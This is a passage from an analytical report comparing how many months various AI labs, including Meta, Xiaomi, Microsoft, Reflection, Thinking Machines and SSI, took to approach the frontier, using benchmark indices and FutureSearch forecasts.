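MiniMax did all this with a small staff. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) counted 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development. That made fewer than 300 researchers and engineers, compared with 657 at Zhipu that June. Spreading them over four kinds of model may have slowed work on the language models, but the other models made possible products that brought in part of MiniMax's money.

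### From MiniMax-01 to M2

MiniMax-01 was the company's first large open-weight language model. It had 456 billion parameters, about 46 billion of them active, and a cheaper form of attention. An ordinary attention layer compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. A linear attention layer keeps a running summary instead:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ, output = q_tᵀ S_t

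Here k, v and q are the token's key, value and query. The summary S stays the same size however long the text is, so each new token takes the same amount of computation. But a fixed-size summary inevitably loses details, so MiniMax followed every seven linear layers with an ordinary one, which could still look up the exact token.

MiniMax said the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would have put it very close to the near-frontier line, perhaps a point below, as with DeepSeek's V3 a few weeks earlier. M1 added reasoning to the same design in June 2025 and used about a quarter as much computation as R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. But by then the near-frontier line was an ECI of about 141, and M1 seems to have been only modestly better than the original R1.

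MiniMax dropped linear attention for M2. Its engineers said that designs mixing it with full attention had looked fine on the usual benchmarks but did worse on problems that required many connected steps, and that the software for running them was still immature. Moonshot's K3, released nine months later, uses the company's own version of linear attention in three of every four layers. Linear attention evidently could work at the frontier, but MiniMax had spent most of a year on a version that it then abandoned.

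M2 was much smaller, with 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, and it was MiniMax's best result relative to the competition. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, a record for open weights until K2 Thinking appeared ten days later. That was seven points behind GPT-5 and about level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first version was seven months old. M2 was almost exactly at the threshold it had to reach, an ECI of about 146, which was the leaders' level in late April 2025. It is about as likely to have missed that threshold as to have passed it at 45 months.

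MiniMax released several updates to M2 over the following months, and Wikiwand's *MiniMax Group* listed M3.0 among the company's products by June 2026. That July, Artificial Analysis included Moonshot and Zhipu, but not MiniMax, among the newcomers within ten points of first place. M2 remains MiniMax's strongest candidate for a near-frontier model, unless M3 does better on the ECI than that omission suggests.

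## Restarts inside established companies: Meta, Xiaomi and Microsoft

Zhipu's head start over Moonshot doesn't seem to have made Zhipu any quicker. Meta, Xiaomi and Microsoft had far greater advantages. Each could fund training with profits from another business and offer a finished model to hundreds of millions of people.

Meta got a model into the leading group ten months after it reorganised. Xiaomi went from a small maths model to first place among open-weight models in about a year and a half. Microsoft restarted 33 months ago and still has no flagship model of its own that ranks near the leaders in outside tests.

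### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta had been near the frontier before. It released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 17 months after the first LLaMA. The model has an ECI of 129.0 in Epoch AI's table, half a point above that month's threshold for near-frontier models. The score is uncertain enough that the model may have fallen short, but it was at least close.

Meta lost that position with Llama 4 in April 2025. Maverick, the stronger of the two models it released, scored 133.0 when it needed about 138. Maverick wasn't a reasoning model, and OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for seven months. Meta also hurt its credibility by submitting to Arena a version of Maverick tuned for conversation. That version took second place, but the one people could download ranked far lower.

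Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which produces training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang, so June 2025 is Meta's restart date.

Meta's hiring was very expensive. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) treats the Scale AI investment as mainly a way to get Wang and his best evaluation staff. It also counts as hiring costs more than $1 billion for the venture fund of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for leading researchers. By the end of June Meta had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI. It later hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines,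 along with three other members of that startup's founding team. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence, so Meta's restart took senior people from two of the startups in the sample and may have slowed them down.

### Muse Spark

Meta described Muse Spark, its first model after the restart, as "small and fast by design" (Fortune, 2026). The company used it to test a new architecture and training method before spending much more on larger models. According to VentureBeat, Meta said the model needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick to achieve its reasoning results. During reinforcement learning, Meta penalised the model for thinking too long, so it learned to solve problems in fewer tokens.

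Independent testing supports at least the last part. Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). It scored 52 and came fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Techpoint Africa gives the leaders' score as 57. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 on the same scale. Meta returned to the leading group on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after the restart.

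Muse Spark may also have been near-frontier on the ECI, but the odds are close to even. It scored 152.6 against a threshold of 152.5, with a 90% interval that spans almost six points, or five months of progress. Epoch AI recalculates every model's score as new results come in, and an earlier calculation gave Muse Spark 155.1. That score would put it about four months behind the leaders' current trend line instead of just under six.

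Muse Spark was weak at long practical work. On a test of professional office tasks, Artificial Analysis rated it 1427, well below GPT-5.4 at 1676. This weakness hurt its overall score more after the index changed. By July, that score had dropped from 52 to 43, although the model had not changed. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only about five points, judging by its 61.4 in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) and its later score of 56.

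Kan and colleagues thought Muse Spark was worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released that month with open weights. But it scored slightly higher than both on the ECI.

### Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.3

| Months since restart | Model | Artificial Analysis score (top score) | ECI (near-frontier line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 52 (57) | 152.6 (152.5) |
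| 13 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | 51 (60) | 154.3 (156.1) |
| 14 | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | 54 (61) | 155.2 (157.1) |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.3, September 2026 | 61 (66) | none (158.1) |
| 16 | Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | 56 (58) | none (159.7) |

Artificial Analysis revised its index during these months, so each score is comparable only with the top score in the same row.

Meta released an improved model almost every month from July, but it fell further behind the leaders on the ECI. Between April and August, its score rose by about 8 points a year, while the leaders' trend rose by 14. Muse Spark 1.1 was about seven and a half months behind that trend when it came out, and 1.2 was slightly further behind.

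Other comparisons put Muse Spark 1.1 closer to the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) found the model level with GPT-5.4, which was four months old, and Kan and colleagues put it roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months old. The ECI scores for Opus 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 are also close, at 155.0 and 154.3. The estimates differ mostly because Opus 4.6 was two points below the trend when Anthropic released it, so a model that matches it five months later can still be more than six months behind the best.

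Meta made its largest gains on the practical tasks where it had been weakest. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it gained 11 points between April and August on the version of the index used in August, which tied it with SpaceXAI. Muse Spark 1.3 then gained four more points on a newer version. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta had reached the frontier. The public version tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 at 61, and a stronger setting available only to Meta's partners scored 62. The public version was also the cheapest model at its level, at 55 cents per task compared with 95 for Sol.

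A score of 61 isn't enough to tell whether 1.3 was near-frontier, which required an ECI of about 158. Sol and Grok 4.6 were level on the Artificial Analysis index, but their ECIs are 161 and 156, on either side of that threshold.

### Muse Wonder and Meta's claim to the frontier

On 12 October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026), and Meta published benchmarks in which they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) counts this as the company's third such claim that year.

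Chen (2026) reported the first outside result in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Muse Wonder Full reportedly scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. If this is correct, the model entered the leading group 16 months after the restart and was closer to first place than any earlier Muse model.

That position lasted about two weeks, until Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to version 5 of the index, which includes many private tests. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored at most 50, at least eight points behind Opus 5.5. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44 and cost $6.95 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and cost $1.27 per task.

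Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a test of the company's earlier claim that its new models were unusually good at unfamiliar tasks. Researchers ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted each model's score on the kinds of task they had targeted in post-training against its score on other kinds. When the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the others. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger base model, since skills from post-training seem to carry over more easily when the base model is stronger.

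This may well be true, but Meta compared the model only with its own predecessor. Muse Wonder Full could generalise better than Muse Spark 1.3 and still generalise worse than Opus 5.5, which would be consistent with its drop when the private tests were added. The change of subjects could also explain the drop, because half of version 5 measures science and coding, while Meta emphasised personal and professional assistance. Muse Wonder Full had the best score of any model on GDP.pdf, one of the three knowledge-work tests, which carries 5% of the weight.

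Wang's description was defensible when he gave it but too generous by the end of the month. Meta was competing with Google for third place among American labs. Kan and colleagues, who are optimistic about Meta, had written in July that even if all went well, they didn't expect it to match Anthropic or OpenAI until the end of 2026.

### Xiaomi's MiMo models

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, formed its first large-model team in April 2023 under Luan Jian. That team focused on models small enough to run on the company's devices. A newer group, LLM-Core, released MiMo-7B on 30 April 2025. The model had only seven billion parameters, but Xiaomi trained it from scratch on 25 trillion tokens and designed it for mathematics and programming.

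| Months since April 2025 | Release |
|---|---|
| 0 | MiMo-7B, April 2025 |
| 8 | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 |
| 11 | MiMo-V2-Pro, March 2026 |
| 14 at most | MiMo-V2.5-Pro, by June 2026 |
| 18 to 20 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro leads the open-weight models, autumn 2026 |

As with Zhipu and ChatGLM, the best restart date is the release of the first model in the new direction, which for Xiaomi was April 2025, though the work must have begun some months earlier. Counting from April 2023 would add two years, most of which Xiaomi spent on a different kind of model.

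Xiaomi could draw on experience from DeepSeek. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2, announced in November 2025 that she had joined the MiMo team, and she soon became its public leader. MiMo-V2-Flash came out a month later. It was a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. Luo can't have designed much of it if she joined only in November, but she may have joined earlier, since reports that Xiaomi was trying to hire her go back to December 2024. MiMo-V2-Pro had more than a trillion parameters. Xiaomi first offered it anonymously on a site for developers, and many users took it for DeepSeek's unreleased V4.

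By June 2026 MiMo-V2.5-Pro ranked ninth on the Artificial Analysis index with 53.8 points, according to MEO Advisors. That was two points above DeepSeek's V4 Pro and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was four months old. MiMo-V2.5-Pro still probably did not qualify as near-frontier, which required an ECI score of almost 155 for a model launched that June. It has no ECI score, but MiniMax's M3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, which had nearly the same result on the Artificial Analysis index, score about 148 on the ECI.

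MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a better candidate. FutureSearch listed it as the best open-weight model in autumn 2026, with 46 points. If that score comes from version 5 of the index, the model ties Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, leads the best models whose weights were available in late October by 14 points, and trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 12. Epoch found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were about four months behind the frontier on average. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro is no further behind than that, Xiaomi reached near-frontier status 18 to 20 months after its restart. But the gap between open and closed models looked much wider on version 5, so this estimate is only a reasonable guess.

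### Microsoft and the OpenAI contract

Microsoft's restart began in March 2024, when it hired Inflection co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the startup's staff, and put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI. The team had already trained large language models together, and Microsoft had one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it should have been among the quickest entrants in the sample.

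Seventeen months later, on 28 August 2025, the division released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house. Microsoft trained the mixture-of-experts model on about 15,000 H100s, roughly as many chips as xAI had used for Grok-2 a year earlier. It started at about thirteenth place on Arena, where an early version of Grok-3 had taken first place six months before.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI probably explains a lot of the delay. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and could use its models in Bing, Office and Copilot, so it had little commercial need to build its own. The agreement also kept Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and limited how much compute it could use to train a model. A new agreement in October 2025 removed those restrictions. A month later Suleyman announced a "superintelligence team" to build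 frontier models.

November 2025 is therefore a serious alternative to March 2024 as the restart date. Microsoft released more in-house models in June 2026, 27 months after the hiring but only seven after the new team began. These models don't seem to have brought the company near the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 points that July, and Microsoft was not one of them. Kan and colleagues wrote that Microsoft had failed to make good use of its access to OpenAI's technology.

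Epoch's table contains one exception. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft's research division released in December 2024, has an ECI of 131.0, a few hundredths of a point above the near-frontier line for that month. It would be a mistake to date Microsoft's arrival near the frontier from this model. The line still reflected the months before reasoning models, and Phi-4 was about ten points below the leaders' current trend. Suleyman's division didn't build it, and its developers relied heavily on training text that OpenAI's models had written. The score is also uncertain, with an interval that extends down to 125.

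Microsoft's large in-house models have no ECI scores. Epoch AI calculates a score only for models with results on at least four benchmarks, so a missing score doesn't prove that a model is weak. Without better evidence, Microsoft is a censored case at 33 months, or 13 months if the count starts with the superintelligence team.

### Comparing restarts with foundings

Meta took ten months, compared with 18 for DeepSeek and 23 for xAI. A startup's total usually includes a long wait for computing power, which an established company has already been through before the count starts. xAI's 23 months include building the Colossus cluster, and Grok-3 came out less than six months after Colossus went online. Meta's data-centre programme was already under way when Wang arrived, and the company trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio that draws on the order of a gigawatt.

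Software is a less obvious advantage. Meta says it rebuilt its training system from first principles, so it may have thrown away much of its Llama code. Its new researchers still brought knowledge of what had worked at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Xiaomi could start from designs that DeepSeek had published, as Moonshot did. Microsoft had a contractual right to OpenAI's technology that no startup could buy.

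A large workforce can also supply training data. To teach a model office work by reinforcement learning, a lab needs realistic tasks, a copy of the software and a way to check the results. Kan and colleagues explain why recordings of people at work help with all three. The recordings show which tasks people actually do. If a lab collects thousands of recordings of the same kind of job, a language model can draft most of the marking scheme from them. The lab can also use the final state of the application to check results automatically.

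In 2026 Meta began recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, and in late May it assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks full time. Mercor, a large supplier of such data, logged work equivalent to that of 4,800 full-time experts that spring. A startup can buy from Mercor, but it can't draw on its own lawyers, accountants and advertising staff. Meta's programme began too late to help Muse Spark, though it may have helped Muse Wonder.

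Meta's restart date is also open to dispute. In its October announcement, Meta said the overhaul had begun 14 months earlier, which implies August 2025. Techpoint Africa, writing about Muse Spark in April, described a nine-month rebuild, which implies July. If Muse Spark had failed and Meta had reorganised again, the months since June 2025 would probably no longer be counted, which can't happen to a startup.

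Restarts therefore belong in a separate group. They show roughly how long research and training take once a company has money and chips, while the times for newly founded labs also include getting both. Meta is the clearest example of a company that already had them, but it had also been near the frontier a year before its restart, so its ten months reflect the time needed to catch up again more than the time needed to get there first.

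Many rich companies haven't built a near-frontier model. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 123.9 on the ECI in December 2024, seven points below the near-frontier line at the time. Nvidia makes the chips that most of these labs depend on, but its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143.1 in June 2026, more than 11 points below the line at that point.

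## Labs that have not reached the frontier

Thinking Machines, Reflection and Safe Superintelligence exist only to build AI, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia can sell other products while their models lag. All three startups have famous founders and have raised billions of dollars, but none was known to have a near-frontier model by the autumn of 2026. Two older startups, Inflection and 01.AI, came close in 2024 and then gave up.

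| Lab | Start date | First model trained from scratch | Strongest model | Months without a clear near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 17 months (Inkling) | Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 22, still trying |
| Reflection | March 2024 | 31 months (Beam) | Beam, October 2026 | 33, still trying |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none released | unknown | at least 28, still trying |
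| Inflection | March 2022 | 15 months (Inflection-1) | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | 24, stopped |
| 01.AI | March 2023 | 8 months (Yi-34B) | Yi-Lightning, October 2024 | 22, stopped |

Reflection changed direction in October 2025. Counting from then, Beam took 12 months instead of 31.

### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Its first model, Inkling, came out on 15 July 2026. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), it is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The lab pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, which implies roughly 10^25 FLOP of pretraining compute.

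The lab wrote in the same announcement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Thinking Machines offers Inkling as a starting point that customers can tune on Tinker, the lab's training service. As a demonstration, the lab had Inkling tune itself to write without the letter "e". The model wrote the training data and the test, ran the job and loaded its own new weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest model than about having one they can customize.

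Outside tests support the lab's modest description. Inkling entered the Artificial Analysis index in thirteenth place with 41 points, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. The top score that month was 60, and Meta's first Muse Spark, then three months old, had 43. Muse Spark's ECI of 152.6 was more than three points below the near-frontier line for July, so Inkling very probably fell below it too.

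Inkling looked much stronger on Design Arena, where people compare web apps without knowing which model built them. It was three points behind GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Opus 4.6. Thinking Machines deserves some credit for not leading with that ranking, which it could have used to claim frontier status.

Fifteen days later the lab released Inkling-Small, which has just over a quarter as many parameters as Inkling. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), it could keep up with the larger model because the team started training it later, with a better mix of data, used Inkling as its teacher for part of post-training, and then gave it two more weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It beat Inkling at reasoning and programming but was weaker on factual knowledge. In October FutureSearch listed the two models at 25 and 26 points on a newer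 version of the index, where the top five models scored between 54 and 58.

Thinking Machines Lab then released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026, 21 months after the lab was founded. The model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores about the same, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 27 points higher.

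The gap is smaller in programming. Inkling 2 Small solved 72.1% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 68.5% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had been within three points of the overall lead in July. Inkling 2 Small also solved an average of 54 out of 69 chip-programming problems, compared with 60 for Opus 5.5 and 63 for GPT-6 Astra. The lab chose these tests and had trained the model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, so the results probably show the model at its best.

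The lab's next release, Inkling 2 Mini, came out on 20 November and was smaller still. It runs on a laptop and scores 20 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The name "Inkling 2 Small" suggests that a full-sized Inkling 2 is on the way, and that model would be a better test of how far behind the lab is.

### Reflection

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou worked on post-training for Gemini at Google DeepMind before they started Reflection in late February or early March 2024. The company spent a year working in secret on autonomous programming and in July 2025 announced Asimov, a tool that answers questions about large codebases (Turing Post, 2026). That October it raised $2 billion and said it would now build open frontier models (Turing Post, 2026).

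Antonoglou told Turing Post that reinforcement learning at the frontier needs an extremely strong base model. Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed, and he saw no other open Western model that was good enough. He and his cofounder, both specialists in post-training, therefore had to build a pretraining operation as well, 19 months after founding their company.

Reflection previewed its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that pretraining took less than four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that the main reinforcement-learning run took four weeks on 10,500. Together the two runs took only about two of the company's first 31 months.

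Reflection announced a deal to rent GB300s at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site only in June. If it trained Beam there, it took about four months from getting the chips to releasing the weights. xAI took five to six months to get from Colossus to Grok-3, though Grok-3 was much closer to the best models of its time.

In August, FutureSearch put the median release date for Beam in late January 2027, arguing that no lab could fit a frontier pretraining run and post-training into three months. Beam was released at the very start of FutureSearch's 80% interval.

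### How Reflection trained Beam to be brief

Reflection tried to make Beam cheap to use by penalising it for every token it generated during reinforcement learning. A simple version of such a reward is

reward = s − λn

where s is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it fails, n is the number of tokens in thousands, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a serious attempt takes 30,000 tokens. A model that succeeds 20% of the time earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average. It would earn about zero by giving up at once, so training teaches it to give up. A model that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.5, and it can raise that to 0.7 by finding a solution that takes only 10,000 tokens.

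Antonoglou described the same problem to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. If a team applies the penalty naively, the model learns not to solve the task. Reflection addressed this by having the model make more than 100 million attempts at tasks. That probably works because the penalty starts to reward efficiency only once the model succeeds often enough to make trying worthwhile.

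Reflection AI says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on hard reasoning tests while using a quarter to a third of the computation per answer, though it calls the comparison approximate. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, points out that Zhipu had already replaced GLM-5.2 in August. Kimi K3 also beat Beam in Reflection's own results, scoring 88.3 to Beam's 80.1 on a test of command-line tasks.

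Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, which placed it tenth among open-weight models at release. In FutureSearch's October comparison, the best open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 46 points, and the fifth-place model overall has 54. Given these gaps, Beam is almost certainly not near-frontier, however efficient it is.

Reflection may release a stronger model. FutureSearch cites a report that the company planned one model in 2026 and a larger version in early 2027. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of holding first place among open-weight models at any moment before 2028. Reflection could run short of money first, because renting Colossus 2 costs about $150 million a month. The $4.6 billion it has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent if it had no other expenses. Nvidia has reportedly discussed investing more or buying the company, and a sale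 could end Reflection's attempt to reach the frontier independently.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised more money than the other two labs and released less. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* lists $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. The total is about $8 billion for roughly 50 people, or $160 million per person. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion.

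Safe Superintelligence (SSI)'s agreement with Nvidia gives it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new platform. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), Nvidia said it invested after getting a rare look at SSI's research, which had reached significant milestones.

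The deal is some evidence that SSI has good ideas, since Nvidia's staff can judge AI research and few other outsiders have seen any of SSI's. But Nvidia also stands to gain, because SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips. Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI had research worth scaling up and needed a big computer to do it. If so, SSI hadn't yet done its main training run in July, two years after its founding.

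Rumours of a launch began within days. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had access to what would be the year's most important model, but didn't name it. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) describes how others connected the two hints, helped by an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

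Globes expected SSI to launch a model by the beginning of the following week, and reported speculation that the model could update its weights as it read. Such continual learning would be a big change, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't retain what it reads in a conversation after the conversation ends.

By October, 28 months after its founding, SSI had still published no model, product or paper. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%, and now estimates a 42% chance that nothing will appear before the end of 2028.

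SSI could still have a strong model that it hasn't shown anyone. Anthropic kept its first version of Claude private in 2022, and SSI said from the start that it wouldn't release products along the way. But the August rumours came largely from people who would profit if SSI succeeded, and the one specific prediction among them was wrong.

### Inflection and 01.AI

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 and built a friendly chatbot called Pi. On 7 March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5, which by its own tests reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance. The near-frontier line that month was almost exactly GPT-4's score, so the model probably fell just short, 24 months after the company was founded. By comparison, xAI took 23 months to reach the line with Grok-3. Less than two weeks after Inflection-2.5 came out, Microsoft hired away most of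 the team, and what remained of the company stopped pursuing the frontier and turned to software for businesses.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, began assembling 01.AI in March 2023. Its Yi-Lightning model reached sixth place on Arena in October 2024, ahead of the May version of GPT-4o. The model needed an ECI of about 130, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to count as near-frontier, but its Arena rank isn't enough to determine whether it reached that score. If it did, 01.AI took 19 months to build a near-frontier model, about as long as DeepSeek.

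Three months later Lee said 01.AI would stop pretraining very large models, which he thought only the biggest companies could afford. Much of the training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and 01.AI later built business tools on DeepSeek's models.

Both companies seem to have kept pace technically with the successful labs until they ran out of money or customers, or lost patience. Both are censored cases, at 24 and 22 months, although 01.AI may belong among the successes.

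### FutureSearch's forecasts

In August 2026 FutureSearch forecast when six "neolabs", new companies with famous researchers and very large budgets, would first have a frontier model. The six are Thinking Machines, Reflection, SSI, Ineffable Intelligence, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs works on world models. Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research.

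FutureSearch updated the forecasts in October, after Beam came out. The October figures are:

| Lab | Started | Median date | 80% interval | Years from start to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | June 2024 | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 6.8 |
| Reflection | March 2024 | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 7.6 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 6.9 |
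| Ineffable Intelligence | late 2025 | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | about 11 |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 11.4 |
| AMI Labs | late 2025 | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | about 13.5 |

FutureSearch also forecast each lab's computing power, funding and number of senior hires from the three biggest labs. To estimate the dates, it started with what each lab had and what it had released, then adjusted for how hard newcomers find it to match established companies. The adjustment added only a few months for SSI but moved Thinking Machines' whole range of dates much later. It also extended the end of Reflection's interval to "never", because a buyer might end the company's independent work.

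FutureSearch gives even SSI only a 10% chance of having a frontier model within 41 months of its founding. Three other labs each took less than 41 months to get a model into the top five of the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek took 18 months, xAI took at most 28, with Grok 4, and Moonshot took 32.

Part of the difference comes from comparing labs that succeeded with labs that are still trying. The frontier has also moved more than twice as fast since late 2024 as it did before, so a newcomer has to improve faster to catch up. Still, a median of about seven years implies that getting near the frontier now takes several times longer than it did for the best labs of 2023. The records of Thinking Machines and Reflection suggest that it does take longer, but they are too short to show how much longer.

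FutureSearch's shorter-range forecasts show no consistent bias. Reflection's model arrived about three months earlier than FutureSearch expected, but in August FutureSearch was apparently too optimistic about a release from SSI. Neither result helps much in judging a forecast date in the 2030s.

FutureSearch predicts that SSI will reach the frontier nine months before Thinking Machines, even though it expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028 and Thinking Machines to have 0.9. Its main reasons are that Inkling scored poorly and that Thinking Machines has other products to sell. SSI has never published a score, so forecasters have no poor result to count against it. A lab that releases a mediocre first model may be no further behind than one that has released nothing, and SSI's lead in the table depends partly on the assumption that its secret work is going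 well.

FutureSearch concludes more broadly that people who invest in these labs are betting against superintelligence. If OpenAI or Anthropic automates AI research within a few years, a rival that catches up in 2031 will be too late to matter, so the investments make sense only if progress slows.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because an investor can also make money if Nvidia buys Reflection, or if Thinking Machines sells customised models to banks while remaining well behind the frontier. FutureSearch itself considers Thinking Machines the lab most likely to become a great business without ever leading.

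### What a top-five place measures

The median dates depend heavily on FutureSearch's top-five rule, under which one company can hold several places. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first with 53 points, followed by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Three of the five were Anthropic's, so only three companies met the rule.

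Ranking companies by their best model gives a very different picture. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Zhipu and Google. SpaceXAI and Moonshot would have failed FutureSearch's test that week despite ranking fourth and fifth, and so would Google, which has far more money and chips than any neolab. Meta could drop out of the top five models merely because Anthropic released another variant.

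A newcomer could therefore pass the six-month ECI test years before it reached the top five. Forecasts for near-frontier status would presumably have earlier medians than forecasts for a top-five place. The choice does not affect the labs' current standing. Inkling and Beam were at least 24 points short of fifth place in October, and no reasonable way of counting companies would have put them in the top five.

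If a lab keeps its models private, FutureSearch instead requires reporting and independent experts to credibly establish that a model is frontier-class. It cites Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders accepted as a frontier model before its release. But experts had good reason to believe Mythos was strong because Anthropic, unlike SSI, had spent years releasing models that anyone could test.

The reporting could be unreliable. For a few days in August, investors' hints and an anonymous model led to headlines about a breakthrough. A careless judge might have counted this as credible evidence, while a strict one might accept only a public test, so SSI's forecast date could shift by years depending on who judges.

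### Labs with other aims

Some of the neolabs would say they aren't trying to top today's benchmarks, and this is clearly true of AMI Labs. LeCun has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level AI, and an index of text questions can't measure a system that predicts how a physical scene will change. Silver could say something similar about Ineffable. Discovery Loop may never need its own frontier model if it can run its research on Google's. The late dates in FutureSearch's table are little evidence of whether any of these three labs will achieve their own goals.

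The reply works less well for Reflection. It promised frontier open models when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, and it began to present Beam as an efficient "workhorse" only when it had a model that trailed the best Chinese ones. Customers value efficiency, as Mistral's early models showed, but Beam didn't meet the goal Reflection had set for itself.

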